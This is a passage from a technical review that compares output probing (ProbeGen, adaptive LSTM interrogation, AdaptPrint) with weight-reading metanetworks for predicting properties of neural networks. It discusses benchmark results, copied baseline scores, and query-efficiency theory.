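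Stacking layers that amount to one matrix is useful because gradient descent behaves differently on a product of matrices. If a single weight w is the product ab, a small gradient step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so w moves about (a² + b²) times as far as it would if training adjusted it directly. With a = b = 0.1 this factor is 0.02, and with a = b = 1 it is 2. Strong connections therefore change quickly while weak ones stay near zero, which favors solutions built from a few strong patterns. Kahana and colleagues cite Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who showed that deep linear networks have this kind of implicit regularizing effect.

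When the target models take images as input, the generator's layers are transposed convolutions. Each layer doubles the height and width of the image, and all but the last halve the number of channels. A value in one layer affects only a small neighborhood in the next, so nearby pixels in a probe tend to vary together, as they do in photographs, even though the generator never receives real training images. Kolouri and colleagues had encouraged similar smoothness more directly by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels.

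Kahana and colleagues tested these choices for image probes by changing one at a time. Adding activation functions to the generator widened the gap between scores on training and test models and lowered test performance. Removing the generator widened the gap further. Fully connected layers, which have no built-in bias toward local structure, did consistently worse than convolutional ones. However, the researchers had to make the fully connected layers narrower because layers of the same size overfitted badly, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of layer type.

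They also varied the number of probes. The scores below are accuracy for the Fashion-MNIST INRs and Kendall's τ for CIFAR10 Wild Park, averaged over five random seeds.

| Probes | Fashion-MNIST, free | Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen | Wild Park, free | Wild Park, ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| 32 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| 64 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
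| 128 | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 32 generated probes scored 0.844, compared with 0.808 for 128 freely optimized ones, and even 16 generated probes nearly matched those 128. Results also varied less across seeds with generated probes. With 16 probes, the standard deviation was 0.006 for ProbeGen and 0.043 for free probes. On Wild Park, the number of probes hardly matters for either method. Increasing the number of free probes from 16 to 128 raised τ by only 0.007, while keeping 16 probes but producing them with a generator raised it by 0.044.

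The Fashion-MNIST gains must come from where the probes start or how they move during training. Each probe there is a pair of coordinates, and the generator consists of two fully connected linear layers. It has no convolutions, and it doesn't restrict the probes, because a linear map from 32 numbers to two can produce any position. Pictures of the probes from the similar MNIST task fit this explanation. Free probes scattered, some of them far outside the image, where an INR's output is unpredictable. ProbeGen's probes gathered around the digit, and a person can often recognize it from the sampled points, even though they cover less than 20% of the pixels.

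On Wild Park, C seems to rely on how confident a network's responses are. More accurate networks tended to put most of the probability on a few classes, even though the probes don't look like any object. Kahana and colleagues tested this by giving a classifier only the entropy of each response, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It reached a τ of 0.877, so confidence alone accounts for much of the method's success on this task. Relying on confidence could make the predictor fragile. Doubling a network's final scores lowers the entropy of its responses but leaves its accuracy unchanged, because the same class still comes first. Confidence and accuracy may stay closely linked among networks trained in a similar way, but they may not among others.

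### What access probing requires

Learning the probes requires much more access than using them. During training, gradients have to pass through every model in the collection, which in practice requires each model's parameters and architecture. Analyzing a new model afterwards only requires submitting the finished probes and recording the outputs. Kahana and colleagues note that this works even for a closed model behind an application programming interface (API). A weight reader cannot analyze such a model because its parameters are hidden.

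Oh and colleagues had built their method around this difference. They trained 10,000 digit classifiers, discarded the weak ones and combined some of the rest into ensembles, for a total of 11,282 models. The task was to predict 12 attributes of a model from its responses, including its activation function, its number of layers, the optimizer and which part of the data it was trained on. With 100 queries, a classifier using learned images predicted the attributes with an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 73.4% using ordinary digit images and 34.9% for guessing. Using ordinary images requires no gradients at any stage, so it also works for models that aren't neural networks. It is also harder to notice, since learned queries look unnatural and could alert whoever runs the hidden model.

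The results of querying depend heavily on how much the interface reveals. Oh and colleagues repeated the test with 100 ordinary images while restricting what the classifiers returned.

| Output for each query | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of every digit | 73.4% |
| All digits, ranked by likelihood | 69.7% |
| Least likely digit only | 54.4% |
| Most likely digit only | 39.5% |
| Guessing | 34.9% |

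The digit a classifier ranks least likely is more informative than the one it ranks most likely, because good classifiers nearly all agree on the correct answer but differ in what they rank last. An interface that returns only the top answer therefore reveals little about the classifier, at least with ordinary images.

The analyst also needs a training set of models that resemble the hidden one. Oh and colleagues trained on networks with two or three convolutional layers and two or three fully connected layers, then tested on networks with four of each. Learned queries kept about 81% of their advantage over guessing. In the hardest test, which changed the optimizer and batch size, the queries kept 70%. *DREAM* (2024) addresses the related problem of a hidden model trained on data from a different domain. Probing can also work on larger networks. Using 100 ordinary photographs, Oh and colleagues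 identified which of five architecture families an ImageNet classifier belonged to 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But they had only 19 such classifiers, and they did not learn the queries because that would have taken too much computation.

The basic method also requires each output to mean the same thing in every model. If the first output stands for "dog" in one classifier and "truck" in another, C has no consistent input to learn from. Kahana and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of ProbeGen, and it would rule out most mixed collections of public models.

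*Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan et al., 2025) gets around this by describing each output separately. Its method, ProbeLog, runs a classifier on a fixed set of up to several thousand photographs and records each output's scores. An output that recognizes dogs should respond strongly to the same photographs in any classifier, wherever it appears in the list of outputs. To search for "dog", ProbeLog uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to estimate how strongly such an output would respond to each photograph. It then finds the outputs whose scores are most similar to these estimates, comparing only the photographs that best match the query.

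This search method requires no gradients through the target models and no labeled collection. In a test with 1,500 classifiers and 4,000 photographs, the top result recognized the requested concept in 43.8% of searches, compared with 0.1% for a random choice. With 71 classifiers downloaded from Hugging Face, the top result did so in 34.0% of searches.

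## Which method predicts better on the standard benchmarks

Researchers who read weights created all four of the common test sets. Kahana and colleagues then tested probing alone on the same sets, and it did better than they had reason to expect from the literature.

The comparison covers four kinds of predictor. The simplest is StatNN, which uses a short list of averages and quartiles for each layer. Neural Graphs is the graph metanetwork of Kofinas and colleagues, here with a transformer that lets every pair of neurons exchange information in a way that depends on the weight between them. Plain probing adjusts every number in every probe freely, while ProbeGen produces its probes with a shared linear generator. Neural Graphs appears three times in the results below because it can also take probe responses as input.

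| Method | Probes | MNIST INRs (accuracy) | Fashion-MNIST INRs (accuracy) | CIFAR10-GS (τ) | Wild Park (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0 | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs | 0 | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs | 64 | 0.967 | 0.736 | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Neural Graphs | 128 | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing | 64 | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
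| Plain probing | 128 | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 64 | 0.980 | 0.861 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

With 128 probes, plain probing beats the probe-free graph network by three points on MNIST and eight on Fashion-MNIST. The two are level on CIFAR10-GS. On Wild Park, the graph network puts about 9% of pairs in the wrong order (τ = 0.817), and plain probing gets between 5 and 6% wrong (τ = 0.889). The MNIST result depends on the number of probes. With 64, plain probing drops to 0.873, five points behind the graph network, and its score varies more between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.026, against 0.005 with 128).

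ProbeGen has the best score on every dataset, even with 64 probes. Its largest lead is on Fashion-MNIST, where it beats the best Neural Graphs result by 13 points. There is less room for improvement on CIFAR10-GS, because layer statistics already reach 0.914 and every other method scores between that and 0.957.

One practical reason probing does well is that running a network applies its activation function, so a probe doesn't need a label for it. Networks in Wild Park use six different activation functions, counting the option of having none. The weights don't include the activation function, so a weight reader has to be given it separately. Kofinas and colleagues do this by attaching a learned label to each node. When they removed the label, the transformer's τ fell from 0.817 to 0.728, barely above that of layer statistics.

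### Adding probe responses to a weight reader

When Neural Graphs queries the target as well as reading it, it stores every neuron's value at the corresponding node. In the two-neuron network from the earlier examples, a probe at x = 2 gives each node one extra feature:

| Node | Bias | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hidden 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Output | −2 | 23 |

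With 64 probes, each node carries 64 such values, and the graph network processes the biases, weights and values together. Swapping the hidden neurons moves their values with them, so the method keeps its permutation symmetry. However, it remains sensitive to scale. If the first hidden neuron's incoming weight and bias double and its outgoing weight halves, the output is still 23, but the first hidden node carries 10 instead of 5.

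Neural Graphs with probes combines weight reading with hidden-activation probing, so its score isn't a score for weight reading alone. The difference between its scores with and without probes gives some idea of how much the querying contributes. Kofinas and colleagues measured this difference on the stored images, both for the transformer and for a version with ordinary message passing.

| Probes | MNIST, transformer | MNIST, message passing | Fashion-MNIST, transformer | Fashion-MNIST, message passing |
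|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 91.4% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 94.9% | 92.8% | 74.1% | 73.1% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 94.7% | 74.8% | 74.2% |

On MNIST, 64 probes cut the transformer's error rate by almost two thirds, from 7.6% to 2.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, they cut it by less than a tenth. The message-passing version gains more there, including four points from its first four probes, and ends up almost level with the transformer.

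Kofinas and colleagues didn't use probes to predict classifier accuracy, but Kahana and colleagues did. The probes had a negligible effect on CIFAR10-GS but a large one on Wild Park, where 64 probes raised τ from 0.817 to 0.888. Plain probing with 64 probes scores 0.885, so reading the weights and hidden values as well adds nothing measurable on this task once the probe responses are available.

On Fashion-MNIST, reading the weights as well as probing seems to make predictions worse. Neural Graphs with 128 probes scores 0.745, while plain probing with 128 probes scores 0.808. The graph network receives the same kind of information as plain probing and much more. It could match plain probing by learning to ignore the rest, so the shortfall must come from how it learns rather than from missing information. Kofinas and colleagues suspect overfitting. They cite a finding by Navon and colleagues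 that accuracy rose by 8% when the training data included nine additional INRs of each picture. Two INRs of one picture can have very different weights, so a network that reads weights and has seen only one of them may learn details unrelated to the picture.

### Random inputs

Learning the probes mattered less than one might expect. Kahana and colleagues replaced the learned probes with random ones and trained only the classifier that takes the responses as input. For the INRs, they drew points uniformly from the square the picture occupies. For the image classifiers, they used Dead Leaves images, which are computer-generated pictures of randomly overlapping shapes and look nothing like photographs.

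| Probes | MNIST INRs | Fashion-MNIST INRs | CIFAR10-GS | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 learned | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| 64 random | 0.899 | 0.832 | 0.918 | 0.882 |
| 128 learned | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| 128 random | 0.959 | 0.856 | 0.917 | 0.893 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 64 random points give better predictions than 128 learned ones. A plausible reason is that random points always fall inside the image, while learned points can move outside it, as some did in the MNIST task. On MNIST and Wild Park, the differences between random and learned points are within the variation between training runs.

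Kahana and colleagues conclude that learned probes are no better than random synthetic data, but CIFAR10-GS is an exception. On that dataset, learned probes score 0.015 higher than random images with 64 probes and 0.019 higher with 128, and the scores vary by only about 0.001 between runs. Doubling the number of random images doesn't help. Random images score barely higher than layer statistics and lower than the probe-free graph network.

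On the other three sets, 128 random inputs comfortably beat the probe-free graph network. Most of plain probing's advantage there must therefore come from running the target model at all, rather than from choosing the inputs well. This also makes plain probing a poor baseline for ProbeGen, whose lead on Fashion-MNIST is seven points over freely learned probes but only two over random ones. ProbeGen still clearly improves on random inputs, by 2.5 points on MNIST and by about 0.04 in τ on each of the two classifier sets.

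Even the classifier that used only the entropy of each response did better on Wild Park (τ = 0.877) than the probe-free graph network (τ = 0.817), which was given every weight and the full architecture.

### Where weight readers win

In September 2026, Sarangi and colleagues compiled published scores for many more weight readers and ran ProbeGen themselves on the benchmarks where it had no earlier score. Their comparison includes benchmarks beyond the four sets. One uses networks that store color photographs from CIFAR-10, and an augmented version adds extra networks for the training pictures. Others use small convolutional classifiers of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and small transformers that classify either MNIST digits or news articles from AG News.

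The table below compares ProbeGen with the best probe-free weight reader in their results. Scores are accuracy for the INRs and τ for the rest.

| Target models | Best weight reader | Its score | ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INRs | ScaleGMN | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| Fashion-MNIST INRs | ScaleGMN | 0.808 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 INRs | ScaleGMN | 0.388 | 0.570 |
| CIFAR-10 INRs, augmented | Neural Functional Transformer | 0.634 | 0.563 |
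| MNIST classifiers | Neural functional network | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Fashion-MNIST classifiers | Neural functional network | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| SVHN classifiers | Neural functional network | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR10-GS | ScaleGMN | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR10 Wild Park | DNG-Encoder | 0.874 | 0.932 |
| MNIST transformers | Quasi-equivariant Transformer-NFN | 0.911 | 0.898 |
| AG News transformers | Quasi-equivariant Transformer-NFN | 0.914 | 0.885 |

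ProbeGen leads on seven of the eleven and a weight reader on four. (HiddenProbe, a method by Sarangi and colleagues that also records hidden values, scores higher than ProbeGen on all eleven.)

Plain probing beat the weight reader that Kahana and colleagues chose, but on the stored images it doesn't beat the best weight readers, while ProbeGen does. ScaleGMN, a graph metanetwork that accounts for changes of scale and sign as well as permutations, scores 0.966 on MNIST and 0.808 on Fashion-MNIST without any probes. Plain probing with 128 probes scores 0.955 and 0.808. On Wild Park, DNG-Encoder, which models how information flows through the target network during a forward pass, scores 0.874, much closer to plain probing's 0.889 than the older graph network came.

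The CIFAR-10 INRs show what weight readers need in order to catch up. Several methods have scores both with and without the extra training networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 INRs | Augmented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWSNet | 0.345 | 0.413 | +0.068 |
| Neural Graphs, message passing | 0.360 | 0.457 | +0.097 |
| Neural functional network | 0.334 | 0.466 | +0.132 |
| ScaleGMN | 0.388 | 0.570 | +0.181 |
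| ProbeGen | 0.570 | 0.563 | −0.007 |

Every weight reader improves a lot with the extra networks, while ProbeGen doesn't improve at all. One would expect this if the extra networks mainly help a weight reader learn that very different weights can store the same picture. Output-only probing doesn't need to learn this, since two such networks already give it nearly the same responses. The Neural Functional Transformer's 0.634 is a clear win for weight reading, by seven points, but the collection was enlarged in a way that particularly helps weight readers, and that method has no score on the ordinary collection.

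The SVHN result is harder to interpret. One neural functional network, the version that treats only hidden neurons as interchangeable, scores 0.931. The other weight readers scored on this set range from 0.809 to 0.872, all below ProbeGen's 0.873. They include a second version of the same network, which also treats input and output neurons as interchangeable and scores 0.856. On the other three classifier sets that both versions read, their scores differ by at most 0.013. Dayan and colleagues proved that the two versions can approximate the same maps, so expressive power doesn't explain the 0.075 gap on SVHN. Scores this high are attainable, since HiddenProbe reaches 0.957, but it would take a rerun to know whether the 0.931 reflects something about weight reading or about that one experiment.

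The strongest evidence for weight readers comes from the transformers, where the method from Tran and colleagues' work on quasi-equivariant metanetworks wins on both collections. (ProbeGen's AG News score is 0.885 in one table and 0.882 in another, but the order is the same either way.) The lead also grew when Sarangi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only transformers above various accuracy thresholds, up to 80%.

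| Method | MNIST, all | MNIST, above 80% | AG News, all | AG News, above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-equivariant Transformer-NFN | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary network on flattened weights | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| Layer statistics | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| ProbeGen | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.855 |

Ranking models is usually harder when they are all fairly good, so some decline is unsurprising. ProbeGen's scores decline more than the specialized weight reader's, and among the good models it scores below an ordinary network that reads the weights as one long list and ignores their symmetries. On MNIST it also scores slightly below layer statistics. The scores on good models are more relevant to anyone choosing between usable models. One possible explanation is that confidence separates bad models from good ones better than it separates good ones from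 each other, but Sarangi and colleagues didn't test that. Their transformers have only two blocks, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### Copied scores

Few of these comparisons come from running all the methods side by side. Sarangi and colleagues state that they copied the baseline scores from the respective papers. On the new benchmarks, they chose ProbeGen's training settings from 27 combinations, the same number they tried for their own method, while the weight readers kept the settings their designers had used. If anything, this tuning should have helped ProbeGen, so it doesn't explain the weight readers' wins.

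Kahana and colleagues also seem to have copied scores. Their results for Neural Graphs without probes on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10-GS and Wild Park are identical to those of Kofinas and colleagues, including the spread. For example, both report 0.817 ± 0.007 on Wild Park. For Kofinas and colleagues, the 0.007 is a standard deviation over three training runs. Kahana and colleagues report the same figure but mention five runs in their caption, and Sarangi and colleagues describe it in theirs as a standard error over five runs.

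The labels matter little, but training length may matter more. Kofinas and colleagues trained their Wild Park predictors for 10 passes over the data, while Kahana and colleagues trained their probing methods for 30. If the 0.817 for Neural Graphs was copied from Kofinas and colleagues, longer training could explain part of the gap between it and plain probing's 0.889. Longer training could also explain part of the rise to 0.888 when probes were added to Neural Graphs, because Kofinas and colleagues never ran that version on Wild Park and the score must come from a new run.

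New runs can also score lower than the originals. For the transformer with 64 probes, Kofinas and colleagues reported 97.3% on MNIST and 74.8% on Fashion-MNIST, while Kahana and colleagues reported 96.7% and 73.6%. The transformer trails ProbeGen in both sets of results. Differences of about a point between papers are evidently normal here, so a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 between methods shouldn't count as evidence that one is better. This variation is much too small to explain ProbeGen's leads of seven points on Fashion-MNIST and eighteen points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 INRs.

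### Do the benchmarks favor probing?

Someone who prefers weight reading could object that the tasks favor probing. Probing an INR samples the picture it stores, so 784 probes would reproduce a 28 × 28 MNIST digit completely. With 128 probes, the task is image classification with about five sixths of the pixels missing, while weight reading requires inferring the picture from the parameters.

This objection is correct for the stored images. Even Kofinas and colleagues, whose method both reads the weights and queries the target network, note that it trails classifiers that work on the original images. The INR scores fairly measure how well a weight reader can decode a function, but they are weak evidence that probing would reveal much about a network that doesn't store an image.

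The redrawing argument doesn't apply to the image classifiers. Measuring their accuracy directly requires correctly labeled photographs, but the probes are neither photographs nor labeled, so a response to a Dead Leaves image can't be right or wrong. Anything the classifier C learns from such responses is indirect evidence of accuracy, as a pattern in the weights would be.

A broader version of the objection does apply to them. Test accuracy and the class of a stored image are both function-level properties, the only kind that can be learned from outputs. All eleven benchmarks therefore measure how well a method predicts such properties, which gives an advantage to methods that sample outputs.

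But the theorems of Dayan and colleagues show that a metanetwork could in principle simulate the target's responses to the same 128 probes that ProbeGen uses, so limited expressive power doesn't explain why weight-reading methods do worse on such tasks. ScaleGMN scores 0.808 on Fashion-MNIST and ProbeGen scores 0.877, a difference that reflects what the methods learned from 55,000 examples. The lower score is still a real weakness for anyone who wants predictions.

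A function-level label also doesn't guarantee that probing wins. The four benchmarks where weight readers lead have function-level labels too, and on the transformers their lead grows as the differences in accuracy get smaller. There is also little reason to suspect probing researchers of picking convenient tasks, because weight-reading researchers built the four original sets to demonstrate their own methods.

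The objection does limit what the scores can establish about a method that sees only outputs. None of the eleven tasks involves predicting a property that might differ between two models with identical outputs, such as the norm of the weights or the curvature of the loss.

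## Fixed and adaptive queries: the recurrent-network experiments

Plain probing and ProbeGen give every target model the same inputs. An analyst could instead choose each input based on the model's earlier responses. Herrmann and colleagues compared both kinds of probing with four weight readers. They trained all six methods themselves, on the same models and with the same objective, so the comparison does not rely on copied scores. Their study also introduced the terms "mechanistic" and "functionalist", which later work such as *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) adopted.

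The target models are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. All of them are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common type with learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps.

### Two collections of LSTMs

Each collection comes from 1,000 LSTMs with two layers of 32 units. Herrmann and colleagues saved every network at nine points between its random initialization and the end of training, so a collection contains 9,000 sets of weights, with performance ranging from useless to good.

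In the formal-language collection, each network learned to generate strings in one artificial language. A string has n a's, then n + m_b b's, n + m_c c's and n + m_d d's. The three offsets define the language, while n can vary from string to string. With offsets (1, −1, 2), for example, the language contains abbddd (n = 1) and aabbbcdddd (n = 2). Each offset is an integer from −3 to 2, which gives 6³ = 216 languages. A network's performance is the share of its generated strings that belong to its language.

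The networks in the other collection classify MNIST digits, reading each image as a sequence of 49 tiles of 4 × 4 pixels. Each network was trained on all of MNIST, rotated by an angle chosen at random for that network, so the tasks differ only in the angle.

The training, validation and test sets share no tasks. The test tasks are also slightly unusual. They use the languages with offsets closest to zero and angles from 312 to 360 degrees, while the training and validation angles are all below 312 degrees.

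### A summary that allows imitation

Each method compresses a target model of more than 12,000 parameters into a summary of 16 numbers. Another LSTM, the emulator, receives the summary at the start of a sequence and produces its own outputs for recorded runs of the target. Training adjusts the method and the emulator together, without labels, so that the emulator's outputs match the target's more closely. A small network can then learn to predict a property of the target, such as its language or accuracy, from the 16 numbers.

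This objective suits probing because imitating the target requires only information about its behavior. The objective does not reward a weight reader for also recording how the target produces that behavior.

Two of the four weight readers are familiar ones, a reader of layer statistics and an ordinary network that takes flattened weights as input. The third, a parameter transformer, treats each neuron's weights as one item in a sequence and uses attention to relate the neurons. The fourth is a DWSNet, whose equivariant layers Herrmann and colleagues extended to cover the connections from one time step to the next. The flattened-weight network and the transformer don't have the permutation symmetry built in, so Herrmann and colleagues trained them on randomly reordered copies of the weights.

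### Probing step by step

Fixed probing repeats the same four operations at every step i:

1. A small network E_I turns a learned code S_i into eight inputs, one for each of eight parallel sequences.
2. The target LSTM processes the eight inputs, keeping its hidden state from the previous step, and returns eight outputs.
3. A small network E_O compresses these outputs into a single vector o_i.
4. An LSTM, E_R, reads o_i and updates its own hidden state.

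After the last step, E_R produces the summary. Adaptive probing, which Herrmann and colleagues call interactive, changes only the source of the inputs. E_I receives the latest output of E_R in place of a learned code:

Fixed: xᵢ = E_I(Sᵢ)

Adaptive: xᵢ = E_I(E_R(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁))

Two target models that respond differently at step 1 can therefore receive different inputs from step 2 onwards. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested a similar idea in 2015 for extracting information from a recurrent model of an agent's surroundings.

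Both kinds of probing take 22 steps on the language models, or 8 × 22 = 176 inputs. On the digit models they take 51 steps, enough for 49 tiles and two markers for the start and end. Because both use the same number of inputs, any difference between them comes from the choice of inputs.

### Identifying one function among n

Herrmann and colleagues also studied a simplified version of the problem mathematically. A program called the interrogator has a list of n different functions, each of which gives an answer for every input. It can query one of these functions without being told which one it is, and must identify it with as few queries as possible.

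They proved that n − 1 queries are always enough to identify any function on a list of n. Any two different functions disagree on some input, and querying that input splits the candidates into two groups. Splitting the groups until each contains a single function takes n − 1 splits in total. An interrogator can therefore fix these n − 1 inputs in advance and submit all of them.

In the worst case, adaptive querying needs as many queries as fixed querying. Suppose function i returns 0 for input i and returns every other input unchanged. Querying input 3 then reveals only whether the hidden function is number 3. If it isn't, the answer doesn't help in choosing the next query, so an unlucky interrogator has to test all but one of the candidates.

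For some lists, however, adaptive querying needs exponentially fewer queries. The proof uses languages like those in the collection, with only positive offsets. With four letters and offsets of 1, 2 or 3, there are 27 languages. Each has a function that takes the beginning of a string and returns the letters that may come next. It returns nothing if the string is complete or doesn't fit the language.

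Suppose the hidden language has offsets (2, 1, 3). The interrogator begins with ab, which sets n = 1, and then adds each letter it gets back.

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| ab | b |
| abb | b |
| abbb | c |
| abbbc | c |
| abbbcc | d |
| abbbccd | d |
| abbbccdd | d |
| abbbccddd | d |
| abbbccdddd | nothing |

The final string has three b's, two c's and four d's. Subtracting n = 1 from each count gives the offsets (2, 1, 3), which the interrogator finds in nine queries. The longest string, for offsets (3, 3, 3), takes 12 queries. Every letter appears at least twice, so the query after the first copy of each letter always gets the same answer. Skipping these three queries reduces the maximum to 9.

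A fixed set of queries has to work for all 27 languages. A query can give information about the number of d's only if it contains the right numbers of b's and c's, because otherwise the function returns nothing. There are nine combinations of b and c offsets. For each one, telling the three possible d offsets apart takes two queries, because every answer is either d or nothing. Any fixed set therefore needs at least 9 × 2 = 18 queries. The gap between fixed and adaptive queries grows quickly with the number of letters. With ten letters, 27 adaptive queries are enough, while a fixed set needs at least 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122.

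A badly chosen input may reveal more about a trained LSTM than about these functions, because the LSTM assigns a probability to every letter even after a string that doesn't fit its language. The interrogator also knows all the candidates, whereas a probing method has to handle languages it never saw in training. The theorem is a reason to expect adaptive probing to help on such languages, but it doesn't predict by how much. Han and colleagues overstate the result when they describe adaptive probing as achieving exponential gains in efficiency on complex sequential tasks. The theorem proves an exponential gain only for specially constructed functions, and the experiments gave both kinds of probing the same number of queries.

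### How well the summaries worked

The table gives the imitation loss on validation models, averaged over 15 training runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Formal languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probing | 0.015 | 0.017 |

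Both kinds of probing clearly beat every weight reader. On formal languages, even fixed probing has only about half the loss of the best weight reader. DWSNet does no better than flattened weights here, although it had a large lead on the sine-curve networks. Training on reordered copies may have made up for the flattened-weight network's lack of symmetry, but that network also had 40 to 55% more parameters.

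The difference between adaptive and fixed probing is less certain. On formal languages, their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.008 to 0.022 for adaptive probing and 0.019 to 0.029 for fixed probing). Two other results strengthen the case for adaptive probing. When Herrmann and colleagues had the emulators generate strings, only those given summaries from adaptive probing wrote valid strings about as often as their targets. The same summaries were also clearly the best for predicting which language a test network had learned.

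When Herrmann and colleagues allowed adaptive probing only one sequence, it learned to feed the target a string from the target's own language. For a network with offsets (−3, −1, 1), the shortest such string is aaaccdddd. This is essentially the strategy from the proof, but adaptive probing learned it through training rather than having it built in. With only seven steps, too few for a whole string, it learned nothing useful.

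Choosing inputs adaptively did not help on the digit models. This makes sense if a fixed input provides information about the rotation angle regardless of the earlier responses. For the languages, however, the useful number of c's depends on how many b's came before.

The digit models also revealed a weakness in the imitation objective. The parameter transformer failed to learn informative summaries, yet its emulator classified digits accurately, even when the network it was supposed to imitate classified them badly. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the emulator had become a good digit classifier that works at any angle and ignores the summary. Accurate outputs from an emulator are therefore not enough to show that the summary describes the target.

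### Where weight reading did better

DWSNet was the most consistent method for predicting the digit models' other properties: accuracy, the generalization gap (how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data) and the training step at which the researchers saved the network. Weights may reflect the training step more directly than outputs do, because it is part of a network's history. The result for accuracy is harder to explain, since probing predicts accuracy well for the image classifiers in the standard benchmarks. This suggests that findings from those classifiers may not apply to every kind of network.

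Adaptive probing was also unstable to train. The best of the 15 runs on formal languages reached a very low loss even with a single sequence, but other runs did much worse. Training was steadier with more parallel sequences, but could become less stable when the sequences were longer than necessary. One likely reason for the instability is that changing an early input changes every later one, so training has to improve the whole chain at once.

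The results also depended on the training signal. When Herrmann and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained each method directly on labels, fixed probing predicted the rotation angle best and adaptive probing did poorly. Imitation gives feedback on every output in a recorded run, but direct training gives only one label per network, which they suspect is too little feedback for learning a good sequence of queries.

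### Adaptive querying since 2024

The leading probing methods that followed, including ProbeGen from Kahana and colleagues and HiddenProbe from Sarangi and colleagues, still give every model the same inputs. Kahana and colleagues mention adaptive selection as a promising extension that might improve ProbeGen's accuracy for a given number of probes. Most of the newer evidence comes from the related problems of identifying programs, identifying language models and estimating test scores.

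*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) points out that the interrogator's task belongs to an older branch of learning theory, where it is called exact learning from membership queries. If every answer is yes or no, q queries can distinguish at most 2^q functions, so identifying one of n functions takes at least log₂ n queries. For 1,000 functions, that means 10 queries in the best possible case, compared with 999 in the worst.

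*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) proves a bound between these extremes. Its method starts with a probability for every candidate program and, at each round, queries an input whose answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information. If the true program f* had a starting probability of p⁰(f*), the number of queries is at most

⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1 / (2p⁰(f*)))⌋ + 1

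For a program with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and half a bit per query, the adaptive bound is 18 queries. The paper compares this with drawing inputs at random and accepting any program that fits all the answers. That method requires more answers as the tolerated error shrinks, while the adaptive bound doesn't depend on the tolerated error. But random inputs are a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that adaptive queries are better than a carefully chosen fixed set.

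Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tried to identify the language model behind a chat service from its answers. They hid 12 models behind 18 sets of instructions and had to pick the right one from 27 candidates. AdaptPrint sends the service questions suited to its topic, then a follow-up based on each answer. It sends the same questions to the candidates and looks for the most similar responses. It also has the candidates continue the first half of the service's answer. The initial questions alone identified the model in 61.6% of cases, the follow-ups alone in 67.6%, and all the strategies together in 80.6%. The best earlier method, which uses fixed queries, identified it in 48.1%.

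Only part of that lead can come from reacting to answers, because the initial questions, which depend on the topic but not on any response, already beat the earlier method by 13.5 points. The lead also shrank, to 87.0% against 78.2%, in an easier test with 12 candidates where the earlier method had reference answers collected under the other sets of instructions. AdaptPrint's follow-up questions come from another language model, which writes a natural next question and is not trained to separate the candidates.

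Adaptive testing of language models has a clearer comparison with good fixed sets. The goal is to estimate how a model would do on a whole benchmark from a few of its questions. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, choose the question with the largest value of

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the estimated probability that the model responds safely and a measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. With a = 1, a question with P = 0.5 scores 0.25 and one with P = 0.9 scores 0.09, so the test avoids questions whose outcome it can already predict. On AIR-Bench, a benchmark of 5,694 questions, six adaptive questions per model gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full one. The best fixed set of six reached 0.89. With 38 questions the advantage was gone, at 0.94 against 0.95. On another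 benchmark, SafetyBench, random questions eventually did better than adaptive ones.

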